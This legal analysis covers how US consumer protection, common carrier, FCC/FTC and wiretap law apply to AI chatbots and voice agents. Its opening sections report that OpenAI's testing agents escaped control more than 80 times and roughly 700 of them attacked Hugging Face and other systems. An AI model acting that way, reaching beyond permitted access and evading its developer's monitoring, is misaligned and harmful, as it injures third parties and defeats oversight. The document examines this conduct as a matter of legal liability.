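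If a judge counts events, each of the two defendants could owe $2,500 per event. OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times, so the maximum penalty would be about $400,000. Counting instead each of the roughly 700 agents that Xinhua says took part in the Hugging Face attack would raise it to about $3.5 million. Both amounts are small for a company that Florida's lawyers value at more than $850 billion.

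The judge could instead count the people who received a misleading statement. If 50,000 people in California read OpenAI's assurances about sandboxes and monitoring, the maximum is 50,000 × $2,500 × 2, or $250 million. California courts have counted this way in advertising cases. In a suit over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a trial judge found about 275,000 violations and set a penalty of $1,250 for each. An appeals court cut the total from $344 million to $302 million in 2022 because the state had not proved what sales staff told doctors.

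Counting more violations would require evidence of who saw the statements. Far fewer people read a company's safety documents than use its chatbot, and OpenAI would argue that customers did not choose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI tests unreleased models. The judge must also consider how serious and deliberate the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford. Still, most of the potential penalty comes from the statements, so Bonta has a reason to keep the deception theory even though the attack got more attention.

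Uthmeier alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida use ChatGPT. If a court counted one willful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

### Whether the statutes cover internal testing

Suing over false safety claims is a familiar use of state consumer protection law, as are Virginia's and Oregon's November suits over Grok. Claims about a product's design are harder, but they still concern something consumers use. The Hugging Face attack, however, injured a company that was not acting as OpenAI's customer, and it came from models that OpenAI was not yet selling. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

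Florida's trade practices act covers conduct in "trade or commerce", which the statute defines as "advertising, soliciting, providing, offering, or distributing" goods, services or other things of value. That definition doesn't include testing an unreleased model. Uthmeier's ten counts don't cover such tests either, because he filed the complaint almost two months before the attack became public. He could amend the complaint and rely on public nuisance, but a court that follows the Miami-Dade gun ruling would be wary of using that doctrine to supervise AI research. His request to keep minors off ChatGPT fits the statute and the complaint much better.

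California's law differs in that it covers any business act or practice. In 1972 the state's supreme court refused to limit it to deception or to dealings with consumers, and prosecutors have since used it against landlords, employers and polluters. OpenAI tests models in order to sell them, so a court could easily call the testing a business practice. Bonta would find it harder to show which branch of the law the testing breaks.

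Bonta could try to borrow the laws against hacking. But California's computer crime statute punishes people who *knowingly* access a system without permission, and the federal statute requires intent. Bonta himself says OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing until Hugging Face told it. That is good evidence of careless monitoring, but it also makes it hard to show that the company knowingly broke in. A prosecutor might argue that a company that sets capable hacking agents loose is responsible for whatever they do, as if they were employees, but no court appears to have decided that.

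Public nuisance may be a better law to borrow, since maintaining a public nuisance is a crime in California and the definition doesn't require an intent to hack. It also fits these facts better than those of Florida's case against ChatGPT. A company that lets dangerous agents escape onto the internet resembles one that lets explosives or a toxic gas escape from its premises, and the company still controls the source. Bonta would have to prove that the danger reaches a considerable number of people, not just Hugging Face. The other incidents he alleges would help, including cyberattacks on databases of widely used code and on a foreign government's health records.

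California's appeals courts disagree about the legal test under the "unfair" branch, but one version weighs the harm of a practice against its usefulness. OpenAI has a serious argument under that version, because a developer has to test a model without its safeguards to learn what it could do if someone removed them. Bonta can accept that and object only to how badly OpenAI contained the tests. OpenAI says it now isolates the tests better, so it will have difficulty arguing that better isolation was impractical.

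California also passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for some violations. The caption of Bonta's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, neither of which requires showing that OpenAI meets a technical definition of a frontier developer.

A case about testing mostly avoids the two main defences in suits over what chatbots say. Section 230 shouldn't apply, because breaking into a server isn't publishing. The First Amendment doesn't protect break-ins, although OpenAI could still raise it against the claims about its safety statements.

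### The nonprofits' suit to halt frontier development

Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits including the consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). They made a far bigger request than Bonta under the same kind of law, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

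The plaintiffs are suing five companies, which avoids the complaint that a suit singles one out. Unlike the attorney general, they can't collect civil penalties, and they must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, in a case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna. It held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time and other resources to respond to a practice that threatens its mission, so long as it doesn't do so merely to prepare a lawsuit. Public Citizen could point to its work on AI. If the case ends up in federal court, Public Citizen will also have to meet a stricter standing rule. The US Supreme Court applied that rule in 2024, when it refused to let a group of doctors challenge an abortion pill based on what they had spent opposing it.

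Proving a violation is even harder. The executives' warnings that future systems might be catastrophic are embarrassing, but they do not prove that developing today's systems is unlawful. The nonprofits' lawyers would need to tie their case to actual events. The Hugging Face attack is the best available example, though it is much stronger evidence against OpenAI than against Meta.

Even a judge who agreed that frontier AI development is dangerous might decline to halt it. California courts can refuse an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law when it would draw them into complex economic policy. An appeals court did so in 2001 in a dispute over how an insurer paid for health care. To stop frontier development, a judge would have to decide which models count as frontier models, how long the halt should last and what would end it, while developers outside the court's reach carried on. An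 order forbidding OpenAI to test hacking agents on machines connected to the internet would raise none of those questions.

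## Could a chatbot be regulated as a common carrier?

Most of the suits described so far would make chatbot companies refuse more, for instance by ending conversations about suicide or keeping children out. Common carrier law would do the opposite, because it limits a business's right to turn customers away.

Under current federal law, a chatbot is almost certainly not a common carrier. It fits the Communications Act's definition of an information service, which the FCC cannot regulate as a carrier. In June 2026, an Ohio appeals court refused to treat even a search engine as a carrier under state common law. Congress could still require AI companies to sell access to their models on equal terms. That requirement would be easier to defend against a free speech challenge than a rule about what a chatbot says.

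### What carriage would require

The duty to serve everyone is much older than the telephone. The first reported English case, in 1348, involved a ferryman, according to the Ohio court's opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026). Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* (2024) gives the example of a feudal lord who told a ferry operator to discriminate against other people's crops so that his own would reach market first, a practice that common law came to forbid. The United States applied the same idea to a new technology in 1860, when the Pacific Telegraph Act required that messages be "impartially transmitted in order of their reception".

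The Communications Act requires telephone companies to keep their charges and practices reasonable (Section 201) and forbids unjust or unreasonable discrimination between customers (Section 202). Under those rules, a chatbot company would have to accept any customer who paid the standard price and charge similar customers the same, and it couldn't close an account because its managers disliked the user's politics. Some supporters of common carrier rules would want equal treatment in the replies too, so that a chatbot that writes a speech for one candidate writes an equally good one for her opponent. Telephone companies have never had a duty like that, because callers supply their own words.

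Common carriers may draw reasonable distinctions among customers, so an age limit would probably be lawful. Refusals based on what the user says would be harder to justify. A telephone company connects two friends who talk about suicide and doesn't listen in. If ChatGPT had to serve people on the same terms, cutting off a conversation with a suicidal teenager could count as a refusal of service, even if it might protect them. A statute could make an exception for safety, but people would then argue about which refusals qualify.

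### Proposals for social media and search

Justice Clarence Thomas revived the idea of treating digital platforms as common carriers in April 2021, when the Supreme Court disposed of a case about Donald Trump's blocking of critics on Twitter. The case had become moot when Trump left office. Thomas (2021), in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Inst. at Columbia Univ*, agreed with the outcome but also discussed the platforms' own power, since Twitter had by then removed Trump from its service. He noted that the law had long required telegraph companies to serve all customers alike, and he thought platforms resembled such carriers because they "carry" information from one user to another. That resemblance, he wrote, may give legislators "strong arguments" for regulating platforms similarly, as ABA Journal's *Can Congress stop Twitter from blocking users?* reports.

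Thomas's opinion is not binding. Goldman, in *Deconstructing Justice Thomas' Pro-Censorship Statement in Knight First Amendment v. Trump*, argues that it is personal advocacy rather than judicial analysis because no opposing party had a chance to answer it. Thomas himself conceded that one traditional justification for common carrier regulation, that a business has become "of public interest", is hardly helpful because it describes almost anything.

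Thomas's analogy to common carriers fits chatbots less well than social networks. A post on Twitter travels from one user to another, but most chatbot conversations have only one user. Thomas noted that governments have sometimes given carriers favours in exchange for the duty to serve, including "immunity from certain types of suits". A chatbot company would welcome that immunity, but its case for it is weaker than a telephone company's. A telephone company escapes liability for a caller's libel because it has no part in choosing the words, whereas a chatbot company does have a part in choosing what its chatbot says.

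Thomas's other suggestion was the law of public accommodations, which covers businesses such as hotels and theatres. It suits chatbots better because it doesn't require a business to be a carrier or have market power. A company that closed accounts because of customers' religion might already face claims under state civil rights statutes such as California's, which reaches online businesses. But the platforms' critics mostly complained about discrimination by political opinion, which federal public accommodations law doesn't forbid.

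In 2021, Texas declared the largest social media platforms to be common carriers and barred them from removing posts because of the viewpoint expressed. That same year, Florida barred platforms from banning candidates for office. Federal appeals courts disagreed about the two laws in 2022, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent both cases back for a fuller analysis. Neither law was written with chatbots in mind. The Texas law covers sites where users communicate with other users, so it would not cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user.

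Ohio tried to get a similar result without a statute. In June 2021 its attorney general, Dave Yost, sued Google and asked the court to declare Google Search a common carrier, alleging that Google ranked results to benefit itself financially rather than to give the public the most useful information. A judge refused to dismiss the suit in May 2022. The Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022) presented the ruling as a breakthrough.

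Google argued in its brief that a search engine has to choose which results to show, because one that returned every matching page would be "useless given the vast amount of information in the universe" (quoted in MediaPost's *Ohio AG Presses To Reinstate Suit Against Google Over Search Results*). In August 2025 Judge James Schuck ruled for Google on summary judgment. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Ohio AG's Suit to Regulate Search as Public Utility* (2025), he found that Google neither transports property nor holds itself out as providing results indifferently. Yost appealed, and the Ohio Court of Appeals affirmed on June 8, 2026, five years after he sued. He had left office by then, and there appears to have been no further appeal.

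To be a common carrier in Ohio, a business must transport other people's property or passengers for hire and offer to do so for everyone. Judge Andrew King wrote that Google Search compiles a new page for each query, which is "curation and synthesis, not carriage". Ohio had compared Google to the telephone, and King responded by considering queries and results separately. He was willing to assume that Google had some duty to pass on the user's query fairly, but the state's complaint was about the results, which Google had assembled itself.

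This part of the ruling applies more strongly to a chatbot, because a chatbot writes most of its reply, while a page of search results consists largely of links to what other people wrote. King's reasoning on the offer to serve everyone is less useful to chatbot companies. He observed that carrier regulation centres on price and that Google charges its users nothing, so a court would have no rate to review. OpenAI does charge, both for subscriptions and for businesses' access to its models.

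Goldman (2026), in *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)*, considers the theory absurd. He half-jokingly predicts a second round of litigation over AI outputs, since Google now puts AI summaries above its links.

### The Communications Act's two categories

Whether federal law treats a chatbot as a common carrier depends on which of two 1996 definitions the service fits. A company is a common carrier only to the extent that it provides a "telecommunications service", which means offering telecommunications to the public for a fee. Telecommunications is the transmission of "information of the user's choosing" between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". The U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* defines the other category, the information service, as offering a "capability" for activities such as generating, storing, transforming or retrieving information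 "via telecommunications".

The table applies each part of the definition of a telecommunications service to an ordinary call and to a chatbot.

| Part of the definition | Telephone call | Chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Between points the user specifies | The caller dials another person's number | The prompt goes to the company's own computers, which reply |
| Information of the user's choosing | Each speaker chooses what to say | The user chooses the prompt, but the model generates the reply |
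| No change in form or content | The listener hears what the speaker said | The text that comes back differs from the text that went in |
| For a fee, to the public | Subscribers pay | Some users pay and many don't |

A chatbot fails on the middle two rows, and either failure disqualifies it. It easily fits the definition of an information service because it generates replies, transforms reports by summarising or translating them, retrieves web pages and stores past conversations. Any one of these activities would be enough, since the definition joins them with "or".

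Under the statute, a chatbot's classification depends on what the company offers, which courts treat as the finished product a customer sees. When a user asks the chatbot to repeat a sentence word for word, the content does not change, so that one exchange looks like telecommunications. But customers do not subscribe to ChatGPT to have sentences repeated, so the exchange does not show that the company offers telecommunications.

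A voice chatbot is not a common carrier. In December 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a telephone number that Americans could call. The telephone company that connects those calls is a common carrier, but OpenAI only answers them, as a bank answers calls from its customers.

*Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, by Public Knowledge, a group that supports net neutrality, argues that chatbots may no longer even be information services. An information service reaches its users "via telecommunications", but chatbots reach theirs over broadband, which a court has held isn't a telecommunications service. The argument seems unconvincing, because the same court said that an information service can have telecommunications as a component, and every broadband connection transmits data over some network. Even if the argument were right, it would only weaken the case for treating chatbots as common carriers.

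### Why the FCC cannot reclassify chatbots

Until 2024 the FCC had some freedom to choose between the categories because the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The FCC classed cable internet as an information service in 2002, and the Supreme Court upheld the choice in 2005. In 2015 the agency reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service so it could impose net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must not block or slow particular websites. It reversed itself in 2018, and the same appeals court upheld both the 2015 and 2018 decisions.

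In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to find the best reading of a statute for themselves. The FCC had just issued an order classing broadband as telecommunications again. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit set that order aside in *In re MCP No. 185*, holding that broadband is an information service. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) summarises the decision.

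The court relied on the words "offering of a capability". It reasoned that a broadband company provides an information service if it lets customers retrieve information stored elsewhere, such as a film on Netflix's servers, even if the company doesn't generate or process anything itself. The FCC objected that by this reasoning a telephone company would also provide an information service, because callers learn things from each other. The court answered that the statute means recorded information, whereas a telephone company transmits speech as callers create it.

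In the same passage the court remarked that "computers themselves do not 'generate' ideas or thoughts as such". That remark wouldn't support regulating chatbots as carriers on the ground that they generate nothing, because a chatbot plainly generates text, and the court treated text as a form of information.

In the Sixth Circuit case, the FCC and its opponents agreed that "edge providers", the websites and apps at the far end of the connection, offer information services. The FCC's description of what edge providers do included machine learning. A chatbot is therefore an information service even under the FCC's losing interpretation, and would remain one if another appeals court disagreed with the Sixth Circuit about broadband.

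The FCC has very little authority over chatbots. Its power to forbid unjust and unreasonable practices covers only telecommunications services. It also has "ancillary" authority to regulate related matters when necessary to carry out a duty Congress gave it, but courts have read this narrowly. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), an appeals court struck down a rule requiring television equipment to recognise a copy-protection signal, because the rule governed what the equipment did after receiving the broadcast and the FCC's authority ended with the transmission. Public Knowledge sees the same obstacle to FCC rules about AI, since a chatbot processes a prompt after the network has delivered it.

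Section 706 of the 1996 act, which tells the FCC to encourage the spread of broadband, is another possible source of authority. Spiwak, in *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?*, calls its current legal status "murky", because the FCC has changed its position on whether the section grants any power. Even if it does, rules about chatbot conversations would do little to get broadband built. The FCC does regulate robocalls that use AI voices, and it has taken an interest in state AI laws, but neither makes a chatbot company a carrier.

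### The speech objection

Congress or a state could avoid the 1996 definitions by passing a new statute, but the statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. The Supreme Court said in *Moody* that a state may not interfere with a platform's curation of posts in order to produce a mix of viewpoints that the state prefers. The majority didn't address the argument that large platforms are common carriers. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, criticized that omission, so at least three justices want to consider the argument.

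Supporters of common carriage rely on *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, in which the Supreme Court eventually upheld a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations. Brookings' *Justice Thomas sends a message on social media regulation* explains that Thomas drew from the case the idea that Congress might regulate digital platforms as it does telephone companies. On this view, the only speech at stake is that of a carrier's users.

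Cable companies passed on broadcast stations' programmes unchanged, whereas a rule requiring a chatbot to treat viewpoints equally would control sentences that the company's own model composes. *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) is a closer comparison. The Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its public accommodations law to make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples against her beliefs. A chatbot company's claim is weaker than hers because no employee writes the replies, but the company can still argue that the state is telling it what to create.

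The Ohio judges took a similar view of search. They accepted that concerns about Google's dominance might justify narrow legislation, such as transparency rules, but wrote that common carrier status "would not avoid First Amendment scrutiny; it would trigger it".

All of this assumes that chatbot output is speech, which Judge Conway was not prepared to hold in *Garcia*. If other courts decide that it isn't, legislatures will find it easier to dictate how chatbots discuss politics. Here too, claiming output as expression conflicts with relying on Section 230. King called search results Google's "own expressive product" and not any third party's property. That helps Google resist common carrier status, but a person suing over a false AI summary could quote it against a Section 230 defence. The quotation would carry limited weight, because King was discussing property under Ohio law, not who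 provides information under Section 230.

### Equal access to the models

The speech objection is weaker when the regulated company sells computing or access to a model and another business builds the chatbot. Renting out cloud servers is closest to traditional carriage, since the servers run the customer's own software and the cloud company has no reason to change it. But cloud companies store and process data, so they too are information services under the Communications Act, and Congress would still have to pass a new law to regulate them as common carriers.

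Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026) drafts a nondiscrimination rule for AI models, borrowing the wording of Section 202 of the Communications Act. It covers companies that reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send prompts to another's model and get replies. A provider could not unjustly or unreasonably discriminate in price, speed or access between "similarly situated" customers, including its own products and companies it has invested in. The provider would also have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* makes a similar proposal and compares AI models to railroads, telegraphs and telephones.

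Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding assistant relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending direct access to some models. A spokesperson cited the need to save capacity for lasting partnerships. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold its own coding assistant. Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting Windsurf off.

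That may be too confident, because Anthropic could have argued that a customer about to join its chief competitor was not in the same situation as the others. The evidence that model companies have lasting power over their customers is also mixed. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates that Anthropic had 40% of spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. But OpenAI had held half the market at the end of 2023, so customers do switch. They reply that a series of temporary monopolies can still ruin a startup, which is true if it has only a few months' cash. The Windsurf episode shows that a supplier can do sudden damage, but it is one case, and Windsurf could offer its users other companies' models.

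The proposal has a much stronger free speech defense than a rule about a chatbot's replies would. It governs who may buy access and on what terms, and the provider could still train its model to refuse whatever it liked. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court held that Congress did not compel law schools to speak by requiring them to give military recruiters the same access as other employers. An AI company could answer that its choice of customers expresses its values, for instance if it refuses to serve political campaigns. The draft makes exceptions for illegal activity, fraud and security threats, but not for lawful uses that a provider dislikes. A ban on all campaigns would probably pass as reasonable, but a ban on only one party's campaigns would not.

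An equal access rule would protect businesses that build on models, but it would not help a teenager harmed by a companion app. It might make the model provider more hesitant to cut the app off, because a provider that refused to serve companion apps for children would have to show that the refusal was reasonable.

### The FTC's common carrier exception

Classifying a chatbot company as a carrier would also remove some of the FTC's power over it. The FTC Act excludes common carriers, and the leading case on the scope of that exclusion is *FTC v. AT&T Mobility*. In 2014 the FTC sued AT&T for selling "unlimited" mobile data plans and then sharply slowing heavy users' connections. AT&T argued that its telephone service made it a common carrier, and in 2016 three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that this exempted the whole company. A larger panel reversed that decision in 2018. It held that the exclusion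 covers only a company's carrier services, and mobile data was not a carrier service when the FTC sued.

If federal law classed ChatGPT's conversations as a telecommunications service, the FTC could still sue OpenAI over its other products but could not use Section 5 against the conversations themselves. It could no longer bring an unfairness case, already difficult, over a companion character that discourages a 15-year-old from going to bed. Courts would have to decide whether an advertisement for the service counted as part of the carrier's business.

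Classifying a chatbot as a common carrier would give the FCC authority over it and take authority away from the FTC. Section 201 forbids unjust and unreasonable practices, and the FCC has used it against companies that misled buyers of prepaid phone cards. But the FCC may decline to apply many carrier rules if it finds them unnecessary, as it did with most of them in its 2024 broadband order. If the FCC declined to regulate a carrier, no federal consumer protection agency would oversee that part of the carrier's business. The FCC's 2018 order avoided this gap for broadband by ending broadband's carrier status and leaving consumer protection to the FTC and the states, as Public Knowledge recounts.

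The risk that common carrier status would remove chatbots from the FTC's authority depends on which law creates the duty. The FTC Act defines the carriers it excludes by reference to the Communications Act and the old railroad statutes, so the FTC would probably keep its power under a state declaration, like the one Yost wanted from Ohio's courts, or under a separate federal statute. Ramzanali and Rajan copied the language of Section 202 but left open whether the FTC, the FCC or another agency should enforce their rule. If Congress instead put AI models under the Communications Act's rules for carriers, it would need to add a sentence preserving the FTC's authority.

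## Do wiretap, robocall and children's privacy laws reach chatbots?

Wiretap, robocall and children's privacy laws apply to some chatbots. They fit chatbots better than common carrier law does because they govern what a company does with a phone call or a child's data, regardless of what its chatbot says. A company whose AI answers a restaurant's phone may be eavesdropping on the callers. A company whose AI phones people at home may be making robocalls, and one that knowingly chats with ten-year-olds needs their parents' permission. These laws do little for an adult who types a question into ChatGPT. Wiretap plaintiffs have made the most progress, though their main victories are court decisions not to dismiss their cases.

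### Parties and eavesdroppers

Section 631 of California's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 applies to anyone who tries to learn the contents of a conversation in transit without the consent of everyone in it. It also applies to anyone who uses information obtained that way or helps someone else obtain it.

A party to a conversation cannot violate this section by listening. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own phone call and played the tape to others. A California appeals court ruled for him because each party to a call knows the other can hear. But in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had asked someone to listen in secretly while she talked to her ex-husband, and the California Supreme Court held that the ex-husband could sue the listener. The court distinguished repeating a conversation later from passing it live to an "unannounced second auditor", whether a person or a machine.

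OpenAI is a party to what a user types into ChatGPT, so an eavesdropping claim against it is hard to make. The successful claims concern businesses that use another company's AI in conversations with their customers. Federal wiretap law rarely helps these customers, because one party's consent is normally enough and the business has given it, but California requires consent from all parties.

### A vendor that could reuse the call

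Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California. An automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's, and she gave it her name, address and credit card number. According to her complaint, nobody told her she was talking to ConverseNow, whose AI takes orders at more than a thousand stores in 43 states. Her claim depended on whether ConverseNow was an outsider or effectively part of Domino's.

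Federal trial judges disagree about how to decide this. Some ask whether the vendor is an extension of its client. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a judge compared software that recorded what people did on a client's website to the tape recorder in *Rogers*, because nothing suggested that the vendor used the recordings itself. Other judges, following *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), ask only whether the vendor is capable of using the data for its own purposes.

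Judge Rita Lin applied the capability test to a chatbot vendor in *Ambriz v. Google*. Misael Ambriz had called Verizon's customer service, which used a Google product that can talk to callers itself or transcribe a call and suggest replies to a human agent. Lin dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Ambriz v. Google*), and in February 2025 she allowed the new version to proceed. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that Google's terms let it use call data for its own purposes if the business client agreed, which was enough to show capability. Google also argued that its software had done the listening and that software is not a "person" under the act. Lin replied that Google is legally a person and had acted through its technology.

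Six months later, Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California reached the same result in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (2025). She refused to dismiss Taylor's suit, citing ConverseNow's statements that it used calls to improve its products and advertisements.

The textual argument for the capability test is good. Section 631 punishes the use of intercepted information in a separate clause, which would be nearly redundant if plaintiffs already had to prove use to establish interception. But almost any company that stores a client's data could reuse it, so the test could treat a vendor that only keeps records as an eavesdropper. In practice, plaintiffs usually have evidence of more than capability. Taylor could quote ConverseNow's website, and in *Valencia v. Invoca*, decided in November 2025, the judge found allegations of both capability and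 actual use. Of these cases, the choice of test probably mattered most in *Ambriz*.

ConverseNow had a better argument, that Taylor never had a conversation with Domino's to overhear because only ConverseNow's AI answered her. Illston rejected this because Taylor thought she was talking to Domino's. An appeals court might be less sure, since a human answering service that takes orders for a restaurant would seem to be a party to its own calls. But a caller who doesn't know that an outside company is answering can't object to what that company does with her card number, which is close to the concern in *Ribas*.

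Taylor also sued under Section 632, which forbids anyone, including participants, to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. ConverseNow's lawyers argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston focused on the card number and let the claim go ahead. She contrasted it with a suit in which another judge had found that a Home Depot customer had no expectation of confidentiality when asking about exchanges and orders in the store's online chat. Most people who type to a chatbot are closer to the Home Depot customer, because they know that the other side receives their words in writing.

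It is also unclear whether Section 631 covers the internet at all, and so whether it reaches typed conversations. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, a customer alleged that the shoe company had helped Salesforce eavesdrop on its website chat. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Converse in July 2025 because she lacked evidence, but judges had asked at the hearing whether the act applies to internet communications, according to the National Law Review's *No Wire, No Violation*. Later that year, a trial judge who ruled for a website operator called the act a "total mess" and urged the legislature to fix it, according to the National Law Review's *California Federal Court Urges California Legislature to Clean Up "Total Mess"* (2025). A company that adds a text chatbot to its website therefore has more defences than one that puts AI on its phone line, even if the vendor reuses the conversations in the same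 way.

Defendants may also object that plaintiffs lack the concrete injury needed to sue in federal court. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025) undermined the capability test. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that routine tracking of a website visitor caused no such injury unless it captured something private. If the paper is right, the mere possibility that a vendor will misuse a call would not be enough. But a recorded phone call usually contains more than clicks on a website, and judges have since found an injury in suits over recorded conversations. Plaintiffs who lost because of *Popa* could still try California's own courts, which don't apply the federal injury requirement.

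### Companies that run the phone line

A vendor has a much stronger defence if it supplies the phone service as well as the AI. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a patient complained that RingCentral, which handled calls for dental clinics, used AI to transcribe and summarise them and assess the callers' mood. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed the case in January 2026, although the plaintiff could try again. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that the judge relied on the federal exception for communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business, because RingCentral sold its phone service as AI-powered. The judge also treated refining the AI with call data as incidental to the service, according to Covington's *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation* (2026).

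California's act also has an exemption for telephone companies. In December 2025 a San Francisco judge rejected a similar suit, *Freund v. Dialpad*, because Dialpad provides telephone service and has built the AI into it, according to *S.F. Court Rejects Claims That Dialpad's AI Enhancements Violate Wiretapping Law* (2025) by Dialpad's own lawyers, Keker, Van Nest & Peters.

These exemptions made sense when a telephone company needed to monitor its lines to keep them working, but they are harder to justify when the company analyses what callers say. A patient who calls a dentist has the same interest in privacy whether RingCentral or an outside vendor transcribes the call. Yet only the outside vendor faces much risk of liability, which gives vendors a reason to start selling phone service.

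### Meeting recorders and the general assistants

Notetaking programs that record and summarise meetings raise questions under the same rules, although they aren't chatbots because they don't reply to anyone. The user who switches on the notetaker agrees to its terms, but the other people in the meeting may not know about it.

In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee refused to dismiss the main claims against one such company, Otter.ai. Otter argued that it only provided a service to the meeting's host. Lee found it plausible that Otter had kept the conversations to develop its own machine-learning models, and let the plaintiffs pursue it as an outside eavesdropper, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). The surviving claims include one under federal wiretap law. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*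 (2026) reports that Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

The federal claim may be hard to win because the host's consent normally satisfies federal law. The plaintiffs could argue that a host who wanted a summary did not agree to let Otter train its models on the recording, but a court would then have to decide whether consent to an interception can depend on what Otter later does with the recording.

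The suit against Granola, filed in July 2026, concerns a notetaker that captures sound from its user's computer, whereas some notetakers join a call as a visible participant. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) quotes Granola's website as advertising that "Other people in the room won't know it's there," which is useful evidence of intent. The paper also describes a California suit against SoundHound, which takes phone orders for restaurants much as ConverseNow does. That plaintiff relies on Section 632.7, which covers recordings of mobile and cordless calls even when the conversation isn't confidential. Other suits concern software that records patients' visits to their doctors, and allege that it wrote in the notes that patients had consented when they had not.

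Plaintiffs have had less success against general assistants. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a class action accusing Google of tracking users' email, chats and video calls through Gemini, because the plaintiffs had not specified what data Google took, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. They may amend the complaint.

*Couture v. OpenAI* gets around the problem that OpenAI is a party to its users' conversations by focusing on other companies. The complaint alleges that tracking tools from Meta and Google on ChatGPT's website captured users' queries, including ones about health and money, and forwarded them with identifying information (PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google*). On these allegations, Meta and Google would be the outside listeners and OpenAI would have helped them. In August, OpenAI asked the judge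 to dismiss the suit, arguing that the plaintiff had accepted terms that allow it to disclose prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). Consent is a complete defence if the disclosure was clear enough for a reasonable user to understand, but a general statement about sharing usage data would not obviously tell users that Meta might receive their health questions.

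### The price of 200 pizza orders

Plaintiffs can claim the California act's $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, according to the National Law Review's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025).

Suppose 200 Californians each call a pizzeria once and an undisclosed vendor's AI takes their orders. If a court finds one violation per call, the vendor owes 200 × $5,000, or $1 million, on orders that may have totaled $5,000. If 80 of the callers first heard a message naming the vendor and explaining that it records calls, and stayed on the line, they probably consented, and the total falls to $600,000. The usual announcement that a call "may be recorded" might not be enough, because it doesn't mention an outside company. At a million calls, damages would reach $5 billion. Most companies facing such damages would rather settle than go to trial, and a one-sentence announcement costs almost nothing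 by comparison.

After complaints about abusive suits, California's legislature passed a narrow amendment, Senate Bill 690, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. The act bans pen registers, devices that log who contacted whom but not what they said. The amendment ends private suits over websites and apps under that ban, and it applies to many pending cases. An earlier draft would have exempted tracking for any "commercial business purpose", according to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026). The final version does not affect suits over the contents of conversations, so Ambriz and Taylor can continue. In October, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) still reported new suits over voice agents and notetakers.

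### AI that makes the call

Taylor might also have had a claim under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 if the AI had phoned her, instead of her phoning it. With some exceptions, the act forbids calls to mobile and home phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed. The act doesn't apply when people call the chatbot, as they do with ChatGPT's phone number. The ban on artificial voices also doesn't cover a chatbot that only writes.

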